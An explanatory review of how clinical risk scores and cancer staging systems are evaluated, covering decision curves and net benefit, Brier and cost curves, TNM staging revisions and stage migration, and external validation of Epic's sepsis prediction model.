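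The clinicians consulted about ADNEX gave a wider range of thresholds, from 5% to 40%, and Van Calster and colleagues found that the model beat both default strategies throughout that range. Plotting the full range from 0% to 100% mostly adds thresholds that nobody would use, where a score's advantage is irrelevant.

If doctors can't say what threshold would be reasonable, no choice of a range of thresholds will help. Vickers and colleagues argue that the score then has no clinical use, because nobody knows what to do with the risks it produces.

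### When a score is worse than no score

Suppose that, of 1,000 people, 100 have a true risk of 30%, 300 have a true risk of 12% and 600 have a true risk of 5%. At a threshold of 20%, a correct score flags only the 100 people at 30%. Thirty of them have the event, so the net benefit is 0.030 − 0.070/4 = 0.0125. A second score gives everyone double their true risk, so it also flags the 300 people at 12%. Of the 400 people it flags, 66 have the event and 334 don't, so its net benefit is 0.066 − 0.334/4 = −0.0175. Doctors would do better to treat nobody than to use this score, although it has the same AUROC as the correct one.

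*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives exact conditions for this kind of failure. A score beats treating no one if the event rate among the people it flags is above the threshold. The doubled score fails because only 16.5% of the people it flags have the event. A score beats treating everyone if the event rate among the people it does not flag is below the threshold. ADNEX passes this test at a 10% threshold, since 20 of the 316 women it did not flag (6.3%) had cancer. A hospital can check both conditions from ordinary counts, without drawing a curve.

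Overestimating risk tends to make a score no better than treating no one, particularly at thresholds above the prevalence, and underestimating risk tends to make it no better than treating everyone at thresholds below the prevalence. Vickers and colleagues mention a British study of cardiovascular scores in which Framingham overestimated risk and had a net benefit of zero or less at one widely used threshold.

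Poor discrimination can also make a score useless in practice. Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023), in a later paper also called *Decision curve analysis*, describe a comparison of two prostate cancer models. The Sunnybrook model ranked men better than its rival, PCPT (an AUROC of 0.67 against 0.61), but had some calibration errors. Whether the better ranking made up for these errors was unimportant, because the decision curve showed that neither model beat biopsying every man with raised PSA unless the threshold was above 30%. Few men would wait for a risk that high before having a biopsy.

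If a score is moderately calibrated, meaning that estimated and true risks agree at every level, it cannot, on average, do worse than treating everyone or no one, as Van Calster and others proved in 2016. A miscalibrated score can also beat both default strategies, as ADNEX did despite underestimating risk at nearly every level. Recalibrating ADNEX moved many women above the 10% threshold. At that threshold, one cancer found counts as much as nine false alarms, so the extra cancers found only just outweighed the extra false alarms, and net benefit rose only from 0.443 to 0.444.

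### Patients who differ

A fixed threshold ignores what individual patients want. Decision curves deal with this well when one strategy is best across the whole range of thresholds, because the choice of score then doesn't depend on anyone's preference. When the curves cross, different patients need different strategies. In the prostate example, a man whose threshold is 20% should have the marker test, and a man whose threshold is 5% should go straight to biopsy.

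Differences in how much patients gain from treatment are harder to handle. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, point out that older men may have a higher threshold for prostate biopsy because they have more complications and fewer years of life to gain from an early diagnosis. Net benefit gives every true positive a value of 1 whatever the threshold, so it can account for the complications but not the smaller gain. Adding the net benefit for younger men at a 5% threshold to that for older men at 15% would treat finding a cancer at 50 as no more valuable than finding one at 75. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting the age groups separately. If they need a single total, they have to decide how much a diagnosis is worth at each age.

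### The burden of the test itself

The basic formula treats the score as free. This is reasonable for a score that uses facts already in the patient's record, but not for one that requires a scan or an expensive blood test.

Vickers and colleagues suggest asking doctors the most tests they would do to find one case if the test were perfect. If they would do no more than 30 MRI scans to find one aggressive prostate cancer, the burden of each scan counts as 1/30 of a true positive, or 0.033, and researchers subtract that from the model's net benefit at every threshold. At a threshold of 20%, the prostate marker's net benefit was 0.0325 higher than that of biopsying everyone, but this advantage would disappear if measuring the marker were as burdensome as an MRI scan.

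The same reasoning gives a quick test of whether a small gain is worth the effort. ADNEX's advantage of 0.0144 over giving everyone advanced surgery amounts to one extra cancer found, in net terms, for every 69 women assessed. A hospital should use ADNEX if that gain justifies assessing 69 women.

### How small a difference matters?

A gain in net benefit of only 0.01 can matter in practice. Vickers and colleagues describe a hypothetical study of 600 men in which a model has a net benefit of 0.1674 at a threshold of 10%, compared with 0.1574 for biopsying everyone. Multiplying the difference by nine shows that using the model is as good as doing nine fewer biopsies per 100 men while finding the same number of cancers, which most urologists would consider worthwhile.

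The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.058), and confirming it would take a study four or five times as large. At a threshold of 7.5%, researchers would need about 12,000 men, and at 5% even 250,000 would probably be too few. The model and the default strategy become nearly identical at low thresholds, so their difference is tiny compared with chance variation.

Vickers and colleagues conclude that researchers should not require statistical significance. They compare the doctor to a traveller who must take one of two buses to catch a train. One bus has arrived on time on 70% of past trips and the other on 67%. The difference could easily be chance, but the traveller has to board one and should take the first. Similarly, a doctor with a patient in the room cannot wait for a larger study. Uncertainty matters instead for deciding whether to pay for more research. If the confidence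 interval includes substantial harm, Vickers and colleagues would still use the model but collect more data.

This is a change of emphasis for Vickers. His 2008 paper with Cronin and others, *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, gave a way to calculate confidence intervals for net benefit. Other statisticians still want these intervals. Kerr and others argue, in an editorial that the 2023 paper disputes, that policymakers need some measure of uncertainty, above all when current practice is to treat no one.

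The bus argument holds when both options are equally easy to take up. But replacing a score that a health system already uses takes money and staff time, which a gain that may be zero might not justify. The argument also assumes an unbiased comparison. If a team tries 20 models on the same patients and reports the one with the highest net benefit, part of that model's lead will be luck. Testing it on new patients would correct for this, but calculating a confidence interval for that model alone would not.

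### Cost curves

Computer scientists developed a similar plot that counts losses instead of benefits. Millard and colleagues compare decision curves with one version, the Brier curve, which shows this loss at each threshold:

loss = 2 × [(1 − t) × share missed + t × share of false alarms]

Both shares are out of everyone assessed. For ADNEX at 10%, the loss is 2 × (0.9 × 20/894 + 0.1 × 164/894) = 0.077. For advanced surgery on every woman, it is 0.103. Lower is better, so the ranking is the same as before. This is always true, since at any given threshold

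net benefit = prevalence − loss / [2 × (1 − t)]

and the option with the lower loss must have the higher net benefit.

The two plots differ only when researchers compare or add results across thresholds. Net benefit keeps the value of finding an event constant and changes the weight of a false alarm. The Brier curve lowers the weight of a missed event as it raises the weight of a false alarm, so the two always add up to 2. This weighting is closer to the case of the older men, who have more to lose from a biopsy and less to gain. But Millard and colleagues find that the weights rarely change exactly as they do in either plot, and they advise working out the weights for the decision at hand.

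The original cost curve uses whichever score threshold gives the lowest loss. If a missed cancer counts as nine and a needless operation as one, ADNEX's average loss per woman is 0.385 at the 10% threshold, but Van Calster and colleagues found that a 6% threshold would reduce it to 0.35. ADNEX underestimates risk, and the lower threshold compensates for this. A surgeon who uses ADNEX unchanged has no way of knowing that the threshold should be lower, so the lowest loss shows what the model could achieve after local adjustment, while the decision curve shows what it achieves as published.

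Plotting both is useful because the gap between them is the most that recalibration could gain. Millard and colleagues recommend adding this best-case line to decision curves. In their simulated example, where 20% of people had the event, the line showed large possible gains at thresholds between 10% and 60%.

Decision curves are easier to use for medical decisions because a difference of 0.01 in net benefit always means one more event found per 100 people with no extra false alarms. The meaning of the same difference in a Brier curve's loss changes with the threshold. Brier curves suit tasks where the alternative is a person who makes almost no mistakes, because zero loss means perfect decisions rather than inaction.

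### The dispute over the Brier score

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) argue in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* that the Brier score can favour the wrong prognostic score. Some researchers have used the Brier score to recommend prognostic scores for clinical use because it reflects both calibration and discrimination.

One example concerns cancer surgery, where 20% of patients have cancer in nearby lymph nodes and two tests for it are available. If surgeons miss it, the cancer comes back, while removing the nodes is a fairly minor procedure, so the threshold for removing them should be low.

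| | Sensitive test | Specific test |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 50% |
| Specificity | 50% | 95% |
| Net benefit at 5% threshold | 0.169 | 0.098 |
| Net benefit at 10% threshold | 0.146 | 0.096 |
| Net benefit at 20% threshold | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.410 | 0.140 |

Surgeons should prefer the sensitive test, but the specific test has a much better Brier score. These scores count a positive result as a 100% risk of cancer and a negative result as a 0% risk. Using the actual cancer rate after each result narrows the gap, but the specific test still scores better (0.117 against 0.139, where lower is better).

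The Brier score also ranks miscalibrated models wrongly in this setting. In the paper, a model that underestimates risk has a better Brier score than one that overestimates it (0.154 against 0.171), but the overestimating model has the higher net benefit at thresholds of 5%, 10% and 20% because it misses fewer cancers. A third model severely underestimates risk. At a threshold of 5%, its net benefit is 0.092, compared with 0.158 for removing everyone's nodes, even though removing everyone's nodes has by far the worst Brier score (0.800).

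*The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* makes the same case against F1, the machine-learning measure that got worse when ADNEX was better calibrated. Among several tests for a cancer with a prevalence of 20%, a test with high specificity had the highest F1, at 60%, and an extremely sensitive one tied for the lowest among the real tests, at 48%. Net benefit ranked the extremely sensitive test first at thresholds of 5% and 10%.

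Flores and colleagues accept the examples but draw a different conclusion from them. The Brier score measures decision quality, averaged over every threshold from 0% to 100%. Take a patient with an estimated risk of 30% who doesn't have the event. At every threshold t up to 30%, this patient is a false alarm, with a loss of 2t on the Brier curve. The area under that line from 0 to 0.3 is 0.3², or 0.09, which is the patient's squared error. The area also equals the squared error for patients who have the event, so the area under the whole Brier curve is the Brier score.

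This explains the result for the lymph node tests. The average of all thresholds from 0% to 100% is 50%, where a missed cancer and a needless operation count equally. The sensitive test misses cancer in 1% of patients and raises false alarms in 40%, which adds up to 0.41. The specific test misses cancer in 10% and raises false alarms in 4%, which adds up to 0.14. The Brier score is correct for a surgeon whose threshold could be anywhere in that range, but no surgeon's threshold could vary that widely.

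If the plausible thresholds run from 5% to 20%, their average is 12.5%. The weights become 1.75 for a missed cancer and 0.25 for a false alarm:

- sensitive test: 0.01 × 1.75 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.118
- specific test: 0.10 × 1.75 + 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.185

The sensitive test now wins, as it should. Flores and colleagues call this a bounded-threshold Brier score and give a short way to calculate it for any score. For a range from a to b,

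bounded Brier score = [average of (y − p\*)² − average of (y − y\*)²] / (b − a)

where p and y are the estimated risk and the outcome, as in the ordinary Brier score. The stars mean that any value below a becomes a, and any value above b becomes b. When they recalculated Assel and colleagues' examples this way, the rankings closely followed net benefit at 5%.

Another test of the bounded score used a real disagreement about thresholds. Doctors can offer tamoxifen to women at high risk of breast cancer, but recommendations differ on whether the threshold should be 1.66%, 2% or 3%. One of the four models tested had been adjusted during training to focus on risks around 2%. Its ordinary Brier score was by far the worst, at 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others, but its bounded score over the range from 1.66% to 3% was the best, at 0.000545 against 0.000662.

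The two sides' positions are now close. Assel and colleagues did not object to the Brier score as a general measure of prediction, and had used it themselves in the early stages of building models. They said they had not examined versions that weight the two errors differently. Flores and colleagues accept that the full range of thresholds is wrong for most clinical decisions, and choose the narrower range by the same reasoning as the urologist.

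An earlier proposal, *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve*, averaged net benefit itself across thresholds to choose between models whose curves cross. Flores and colleagues object that this average has no clear meaning when patients disagree about the burden of treatment, since net benefit gives a true positive the same value for all of them. Their own score also assumes, among other things, that a missed event is equally bad at every threshold in the range. That is plausible for women who differ only in how they feel about taking tamoxifen, but less plausible for prostate biopsy in men of 50 and 75.

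A bounded score is most useful when decision curves cross inside the plausible range and a health system can adopt only one model. If one curve is highest throughout, there is no need to average. A bounded score also doesn't check the accuracy of risk estimates outside its range. The adjusted tamoxifen model could give a woman with a 5% risk an estimate of 30% without penalty, because doctors would offer her the drug either way. Its poor ordinary Brier score is a reason not to show patients its estimates.

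Some researchers now build scores to maximise net benefit. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (Chi and Birbil, 2026) describes a method that searches for the small whole-number points, like those on a bedside scoring card, that give the highest total net benefit over a chosen set of thresholds. On eight public data sets and a large set of credit records, the method was competitive with standard ones. Scores built this way depend more on the chosen thresholds than ordinary scores do, so a hospital whose doctors act at different thresholds would have to test them again at those thresholds.

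## How cancer staging systems are compared and revised

Net benefit requires a decision threshold, and a cancer stage doesn't have one because surgeons, trial organisers and cancer registries use it for different decisions. The committees that compare and revise staging systems therefore use other criteria, some of which are not statistical.

### From 32 combinations to a few stages

Most staging of solid tumours uses the TNM system. The Union for International Cancer Control (UICC) published the first edition in 1968. *TNM-O*, a paper on handling the codes in software, explains the letters. T runs from T1 to T4 as the tumour gets larger or spreads locally. N runs from N0, for no cancer in nearby lymph nodes, to N3. M0 means the cancer has not spread to distant parts of the body, and M1 means it has. The UICC and the American Joint Committee on Cancer (AJCC) agree on the definitions and publish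 them in manuals that doctors use worldwide.

Four T categories, four N categories and two M categories make 32 combinations, too many for everyday use. Committees therefore group them into a few stages, usually I to IV.

The latest staging revision for cancer of the nasopharynx, the space behind the nose, shows how stage groups can be redrawn. *Ninth Version of the AJCC and UICC Nasopharyngeal Cancer TNM Staging Classification* describes an analysis of 3,205 patients without distant spread. The researchers first used recursive partitioning, which repeatedly splits patients into the groups whose survival differs most, and obtained three groups. They then checked the hazard ratio for each combination of tumour and lymph-node categories, which compares its death rate with that of a reference group, after adjusting for age and sex. Combinations with ratios up to 2.5 became stage I, those with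 ratios from 2.5 to 5 became stage II, and those with higher ratios became stage III. This moved small tumours with N2 lymph nodes from the best group to the middle one. The combinations left in stage I had five-year survival rates between 94.8% and 98.4%.

### What a stage is for

A hospital can replace a risk score whenever a better one appears, but a staging system is harder to replace because doctors also use its stages to describe cancers to each other. Detterbeck, Nishimura and colleagues (2022), in *The International Association for the Study of Lung Cancer staging project*, describe stage as a shared vocabulary for how far a cancer has spread. Doctors need it to report results, compare treatments and judge whether a trial applies to their patient, so it has to stay fairly stable and work the same way worldwide.

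In *Prognostic Markers Beyond TNM* (2024), the pathologist Carolyn Compton adds that anatomical staging lets researchers compare today's patients with similar patients from the past 70 years. In low- and middle-income countries, it is the only classification doctors have. A staging system that required an expensive genetic test would be unusable in many of those countries, however well it predicted survival.

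Detterbeck, Rami-Porta and colleagues (2023), who lead the lung cancer staging committee, write in *The Only Constant Is Change* that stage classification "is not designed to be a prognostic model or a treatment guideline". They still use survival as a major tool for deciding where one category ends and the next begins. Age, general health and treatment also affect survival, but the committee leaves them out because they do not describe the extent of the tumour.

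### Four criteria and seven schemes

Groome, Schulze and colleagues (2002), in *A comparison of published head and neck stage groupings in laryngeal cancer*, set out four criteria for a good grouping:

- Hazard consistency: the combinations within a stage have similar survival.
- Hazard discrimination: survival differs between stages.
- Outcome prediction: the stages predict well who will be cured.
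- Balance: patients are spread fairly evenly across the stages.

Two ways of grouping 400 invented patients show how the criteria work.

| Combination | Patients | Five-year survival | Scheme A | Scheme B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1N0 | 100 | 90% | I | I |
| T2N0 | 100 | 80% | II | II |
| T1N1 | 50 | 78% | III | II |
| T3N0 | 100 | 60% | III | III |
| T3N1 | 50 | 40% | III | III |

Scheme A puts every patient with an affected lymph node in stage III. That stage contains half of all patients, and survival within it ranges from 40% to 78%. Scheme B moves the T1N1 patients to stage II, where patients have almost the same survival. This narrows the range within stage III to 20 percentage points and widens the gap between stages II and III from about 21 points to 26. The groups are also more even in size, and the AUROC for death within five years rises from 0.67 to 0.70.

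The criteria can also conflict. If every combination of T and N had its own stage, each stage would be consistent, but T2N0 and T1N1 would be separate stages with nearly identical survival.

Groome and colleagues tested the official UICC/AJCC grouping and six alternatives on 861 patients with laryngeal cancer in Ontario and 642 in southern Norway. They combined the four criteria into a summary score from 0 (best) to 7 (worst). The seven schemes' scores ranged from 0.9 to 5.1 in Ontario and from 1.8 to 5.7 in Norway, and their ranking differed between the two places.

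TANIS-7 was the best scheme overall, coming first in Ontario and second in Norway. TANIS ("T and N integer score") adds the T and N numbers, so a T3N1 tumour scores 4. The official grouping came fifth in Ontario and last in Norway, which made it sixth overall. Its designers had defined it without testing it on data.

A summary score depends on how its criteria are weighted, and different weights might have changed the ranking. But TANIS-7 did well in two countries, so its ranking first is less likely to be due to chance. The official grouping did poorly in both countries, which is a good reason to test stage groupings before adopting them, as Groome and colleagues recommend.

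Researchers still use these criteria and still find that they conflict. Vuity (2018), in *Is the 8th edition of the Union for International Cancer Control*, found that the eighth edition's T categories for mouth cancer distributed patients more evenly than the seventh edition's. But the new categories did not separate patients with T3 tumours from those with T4 tumours by survival.

### Three measures that can disagree

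In *Comparing tumour staging and grading systems* (2000), Begg, Cramer and colleagues compared three statistical measures of how well a staging system predicts survival in thymoma, a rare tumour of the thymus gland in the chest: explained variation, the AUROC, and concordance between stage and survival time. They found strengths and weaknesses in each measure. They also wanted a staging system to have few categories, with a clearly different outlook in each.

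Explained variation is the share of the differences in patients' outcomes that stage accounts for. For survival to a fixed date, one version is the scaled Brier score, calculated with each stage's death rate as the estimated risk. This score and the AUROC can rank schemes differently. Suppose 30 of 100 patients die within five years, and two schemes each divide the patients into two stages.

| | Scheme X | Scheme Y |
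|---|---|---|
| Worse stage | 10 patients, 10 die | 50 patients, 25 die |
| Better stage | 90 patients, 20 die | 50 patients, 5 die |
| Explained variation | 26% | 19% |
| AUROC | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Scheme X identifies a few patients who are certain to die, which raises its explained variation. But scheme X also puts 20 of the 30 patients who died in the same stage as all the survivors, so most pairs of one patient who died and one who survived are tied, which lowers its AUROC. Scheme X might be better for sparing patients an operation that cannot help them, and scheme Y for dividing trial participants into two groups of useful size.

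Concordance, like Harrell's c, also depends on who died first, so it can favour a scheme that separates deaths in the first year from deaths in the fourth. Concordance and the AUROC require the stages to have an order, but explained variation does not. Begg and colleagues note that some staging systems have no such order.

Thymic tumours had no official TNM stages until the AJCC's eighth edition in 2017, according to the reference site PathologyOutlines. The ninth edition has since redefined the T categories. *A single-center external validation and refinement of the 9th TNM staging system* (2026) found that this raised the number of T2 patients at one hospital from 20 to 63. But 76% of the patients were T1 under both editions, so the categories remained unbalanced. The researchers proposed further changes, including merging most of T3 with T4. With these changes, survival differed significantly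 between stages II and IIIA. They tested the changes on the same patients whose data had suggested them, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere.

### Rules for endorsing calculators

Even a good staging system gives everyone in a stage the same prognosis. Michael Kattan, who builds risk calculators, called staging "too coarse" in Cleveland Clinic's *Better prognostic models would aid precision treatment*.

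Adding facts to the stages soon makes them unmanageable. For breast cancer, the AJCC's eighth edition added tumour grade, which has three levels, and three protein tests with two results each. That turned 32 combinations into 768, and three more yes-or-no tests would make 6,144. The added facts do matter, as Compton cites a large data set in which the new groups changed the stage of 40% of patients. But a calculator can handle many more facts than a table of stages and give each patient a percentage.

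The AJCC therefore decided to endorse calculators as well as publish stages. After a two-day meeting, its experts drew up 13 inclusion criteria and 3 exclusion criteria, which Kattan, Hess and colleagues (2016) describe in *American Joint Committee on Cancer acceptance criteria for inclusion of risk models*. The criteria focus on measured performance, clear instructions for use and clinical relevance. To be endorsed, a calculator had to meet all the inclusion criteria and none of the exclusion criteria, so a good c-statistic could not make up for a failure elsewhere. The AJCC planned to send the checklist to calculator developers and invite them to submit their work, according to The ASCO Post's *New AJCC Precision Medicine Guidelines Aimed at Improving Personalized Cancer Treatment Plans*.

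The AJCC endorsed few calculators. It reviewed 30 for breast cancer and endorsed two, Adjuvant! Online and PREDICT-Plus. For prostate cancer, it endorsed models only for metastatic disease that no longer responds to hormone treatment. No model for cancer confined to the prostate met the criteria. *Incorporating Prognostic Biomarkers into Risk Assessment Models and TNM Staging* describes these criteria as stringent, with requirements on overall survival and on how well a model works in other patients.

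One of the two endorsed breast cancer calculators, Adjuvant! Online, then became unavailable to doctors. Compton listed it as unavailable in an earlier talk, *AJCC Session Panel Discussion*, and again in March 2024. In the earlier talk, Compton also promised that the AJCC would keep reviewing new calculators. In the 2024 slides, Compton named the same two for breast cancer and repeated the count of 30, but left out that promise. Compton instead offered the criteria to developers as a guide and encouraged calculators that use the AJCC's own staging content. The scheme appears to have become a published checklist, with little sign of continuing endorsements.

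### The ninth edition for lung cancer

The N categories for lung cancer had not changed since 1987. N2 meant cancer in the lymph nodes of the central chest on the same side as the tumour. *Validation of the 9th Edition of the TNM Classification* points out that a tiny deposit in a single node counted the same as bulky disease in several places.

Committees had twice before considered dividing N2. For the seventh edition, they had too few cases to check the division in every T category. For the eighth, the evidence came from patients whose lymph nodes had been surgically removed, and the committee could not confirm it in patients staged by scans and biopsies.

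For the ninth edition, the International Association for the Study of Lung Cancer collected records on 124,581 patients diagnosed between 2011 and 2019 (Fong, Olive and colleagues, 2025, *Ninth Edition of the Tumor, Node, and Metastasis Classification of Lung Cancer*). After exclusions, 76,518 patients remained for the analysis of stage groups.

Osarogiagbon, Van Schil and colleagues (2023) report in *The IASLC Lung Cancer Staging Project* that the committee set no fixed threshold for statistical significance when assessing the N categories, because even trivial differences can be significant in a database this large. Members disagreed about the smallest difference in five-year survival that would justify separate categories, with answers from 2.5 to 10 percentage points. They settled on 5 points as a rough benchmark and agreed to look harder at any proposal that was statistically significant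 but fell short of 5 points, or that reached 5 points but was not statistically significant.

Before the main analysis, the committee ruled out using the number of cancerous lymph nodes, although several studies had found that it predicts survival and doctors already use it to stage cancer of the oesophagus. Radiologists can't reliably count individual lung nodes on a scan, and nodes often break into fragments during surgery. The committee concentrated instead on stations, the named locations on a standard map of the chest's lymph nodes, and on larger zones made up of several stations. It worried that any kind of counting would be difficult in hospitals without modern scanners.

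The committee also gave priority to staging by scans and biopsies, because every patient can have it, while only a minority have surgery. New categories had to fit inside the old ones where possible, with minimal change to the groups for which trials had already established treatments.

Rami-Porta, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *The International Association for the Study of Lung Cancer Lung Cancer Staging*, then tested several ways of grouping the combinations into stages. They used recursive partitioning and regression, compared survival within and between the proposed stages, and checked whether the results held broadly across different kinds of patients. The ninth edition, which took effect in January 2025, splits N2 into N2a (one station) and N2b (several). Four kinds of tumour changed stage, as *Implementation of the 9th TNM for lung cancer* sets out:

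| Tumour and nodes | Eighth edition | Ninth edition |
|---|---|---|
| T1N1 | IIB | IIA |
| T1N2a | IIIA | IIB |
| T2N2b | IIIA | IIIB |
| T3N2a | IIIB | IIIA |

The new edition also separates patients with several distant metastases in one organ system (M1c1) from those with metastases in more than one (M1c2), but leaves both in stage IVB.

A new stage does not automatically change treatment. *Contemporary Lung Cancer Nodal Staging and Therapeutic Decision-Making* (2026) advises doctors to use the N2 split when planning surgery, but not to refuse patients drug treatment around the operation just because they have N2b disease. The main trials of that treatment included such patients.

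Revisions of this kind usually add little to overall prediction. Between the seventh and eighth editions, explained variation rose only from 67.5% to 68.3% for staging before surgery, and from 45.7% to 46.9% for staging after it, according to *Future Perspectives on the TNM Staging for Lung Cancer*.

*Out with the old* (Ferreira, Campos and colleagues, 2025), an early test of the ninth edition, restaged 914 patients from a hospital in Porto, and only 42 changed stage. Median survival was 74 weeks for patients with N2a lymph node disease and 71 weeks for those with N2b, a difference that was not significant. Survival differed much more between the two categories of distant metastases, with a median of 68 weeks for M1c1 and 25 weeks for M1c2, although this division does not change any patient's stage.

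This is weak evidence against the N2 split. The study was small, and doctors took the biopsies before the new rules, so they may have missed affected stations and labelled some N2b patients as N2a. But Ferreira and colleagues say the split makes the procedure longer and more expensive, because doctors now have to sample every station in the central chest on the tumour's side. They conclude that the new edition improves prognostic accuracy, but their lymph node results do not show this.

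### Stage migration

The survival rate can rise in every stage of a cancer without any patient living longer. Suppose 100 patients have early cancer and 80 of them survive five years, while 100 have advanced cancer and 20 survive. A new scan then finds small metastases in 20 of the early patients, 10 of whom will survive, so doctors move these 20 to the advanced group. The survival rate rises from 80% to 87.5% in the early group and from 20% to 25% in the advanced group, but the total number of survivors is still 100.

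| | Before the new scan | After the new scan |
|---|---|---|
| Early stage | 80 of 100 survive (80%) | 70 of 80 survive (87.5%) |
| Advanced stage | 20 of 100 survive (20%) | 30 of 120 survive (25%) |
| All patients | 100 of 200 survive (50%) | 100 of 200 survive (50%) |

The 20 patients had a worse outlook than the rest of the early group but a better one than the advanced group, so reclassifying them as advanced raised both groups' averages.

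*The Will Rogers Phenomenon* (Feinstein, Sosin and Wells, 1985) compared people first treated for lung cancer in 1977 with people treated at the same hospitals between 1953 and 1964. Six-month survival was higher in 1977 in all three main TNM stages, but the later patients had also received many new kinds of scan, which revealed metastases that doctors would once have missed. When the researchers grouped patients by their symptoms, which new scans do not alter, survival in the two periods was similar.

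Survival had also risen across all patients. Stage migration cannot explain that rise, because moving patients between stages doesn't change the overall rate. Judged by the older diagnostic methods, the 1977 patients had a better outlook from the start.

More thorough surgery can have the same effect as a better scan. *What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?* (2026) examines a standard for judging lung surgeons by how many lymph node stations they sample. Surgeons who sample more stations find more hidden cancer and move those patients to a higher stage, so their results look better within each stage even if no patient benefits. Moving patients between stages does not change survival across all patients.

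A new edition of the staging manual can also cause stage migration. When one British cancer network switched from the sixth to the seventh edition for oesophageal cancer, 11.9% of patients changed stage, and survival in stages I and II changed artificially, according to *Relative prognostic value of TNM7 vs TNM6 in staging oesophageal cancer*. In Porto, median survival in stage IIIA lung cancer was 143 weeks under the eighth edition and 119 under the ninth. Median survival across stages IIA to IIIC combined was 110 weeks under both editions, because the patients were the same.

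When patients move between stages, a revision can seem to assign more advanced stages than it does. *From TNM 8 to TNM 9* (2025) reports that the ninth edition put more lung cancer patients in advanced stages, particularly IIIA. But the only tumours the new rules move into IIIA are T3N2a, which were previously IIIB.

Because N2a and N2b together make up the old N2, a registry can assign eighth-edition stages to new lung cancer patients. It can assign the new stages to earlier patients only if their records show how many stations had cancer. Researchers comparing lung cancer survival before and after 2025 can therefore use the eighth edition for everyone, which removes the migration caused by the new rules but not that caused by better scans.

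## Testing scores in new places and on patient outcomes

The seven staging schemes for laryngeal cancer ranked differently in Ontario and Norway, and risk scores can be just as unstable. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* (Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022) describes three kinds of external validation. Temporal validation tests a score on more recent patients, geographic validation in another location, and domain validation in a different kind of care, such as using a hospital score in general practice. Methodologists consider domain validation the strongest test because conditions differ most from those in which the score was developed.

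Collins and colleagues object to calling any score "validated". Performance varies between places and periods, so one good result doesn't guarantee the next.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, the health-record software company Epic Systems released a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

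Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations and found an AUROC of 0.63 (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026, *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*). At the alert threshold score of 6, it missed 67% of sepsis cases and still raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026, *RISED*). Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*), so staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one case.

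Epic replied that the threshold was low and would be expected to produce more false positives, as Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reported. This defence is weak because a higher threshold would have missed even more cases, and the AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. Epic itself had suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

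The choice of outcome explains more of the gap. Epic's developers had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, which clinicians had already recognised. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official American ones and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had intervened.

Other hospitals also got disappointing results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and found an average AUROC of 0.65. The heterogeneity index was 99.7%, which means almost all the variation in results came from real differences between hospitals or studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to what any one hospital should expect.

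In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital system can tune on data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
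| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that detects 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

On the same encounters, the original version had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84, so the new one ranks patients much better. But only the new version was tuned locally, and the study can't show how much of the gain came from tuning rather than the new design.

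False alarms remain a problem. In the table's positive predictive values, an alert counts as correct even if sepsis developed days later. If an alert counted as correct only if sepsis followed within 12 hours, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

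### What differs between hospitals

The threshold that detects 60% of cases ranges from 14 to 37 across the four systems, so a hospital that copied its threshold from another could miss many cases or raise many false alarms. The AUROC also varies by 0.10, although all four systems used the same product and the same definition of sepsis.

Part of the reason is the mix of patients. At Emory and MetroHealth, where the AUROC was highest, half of all encounters lasted about five hours or less. Many of these patients were probably not very ill, and a model can easily rank them below someone with sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this from 198,494 encounters in a Massachusetts hospital system. The second version had an AUROC of 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the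 emergency department. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and very few of those patients had sepsis.

Prevalence also differs between health systems. MetroHealth had the best AUROC of the four, but its alerts were correct less often than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

Hospitals also measure different things at different times. The second version gives unreliable scores in the first hour unless the patient has had a blood count, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour before having one. This excluded 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If those patients count as missed, the model's sensitivity at Michigan falls from 60% to about 42%.

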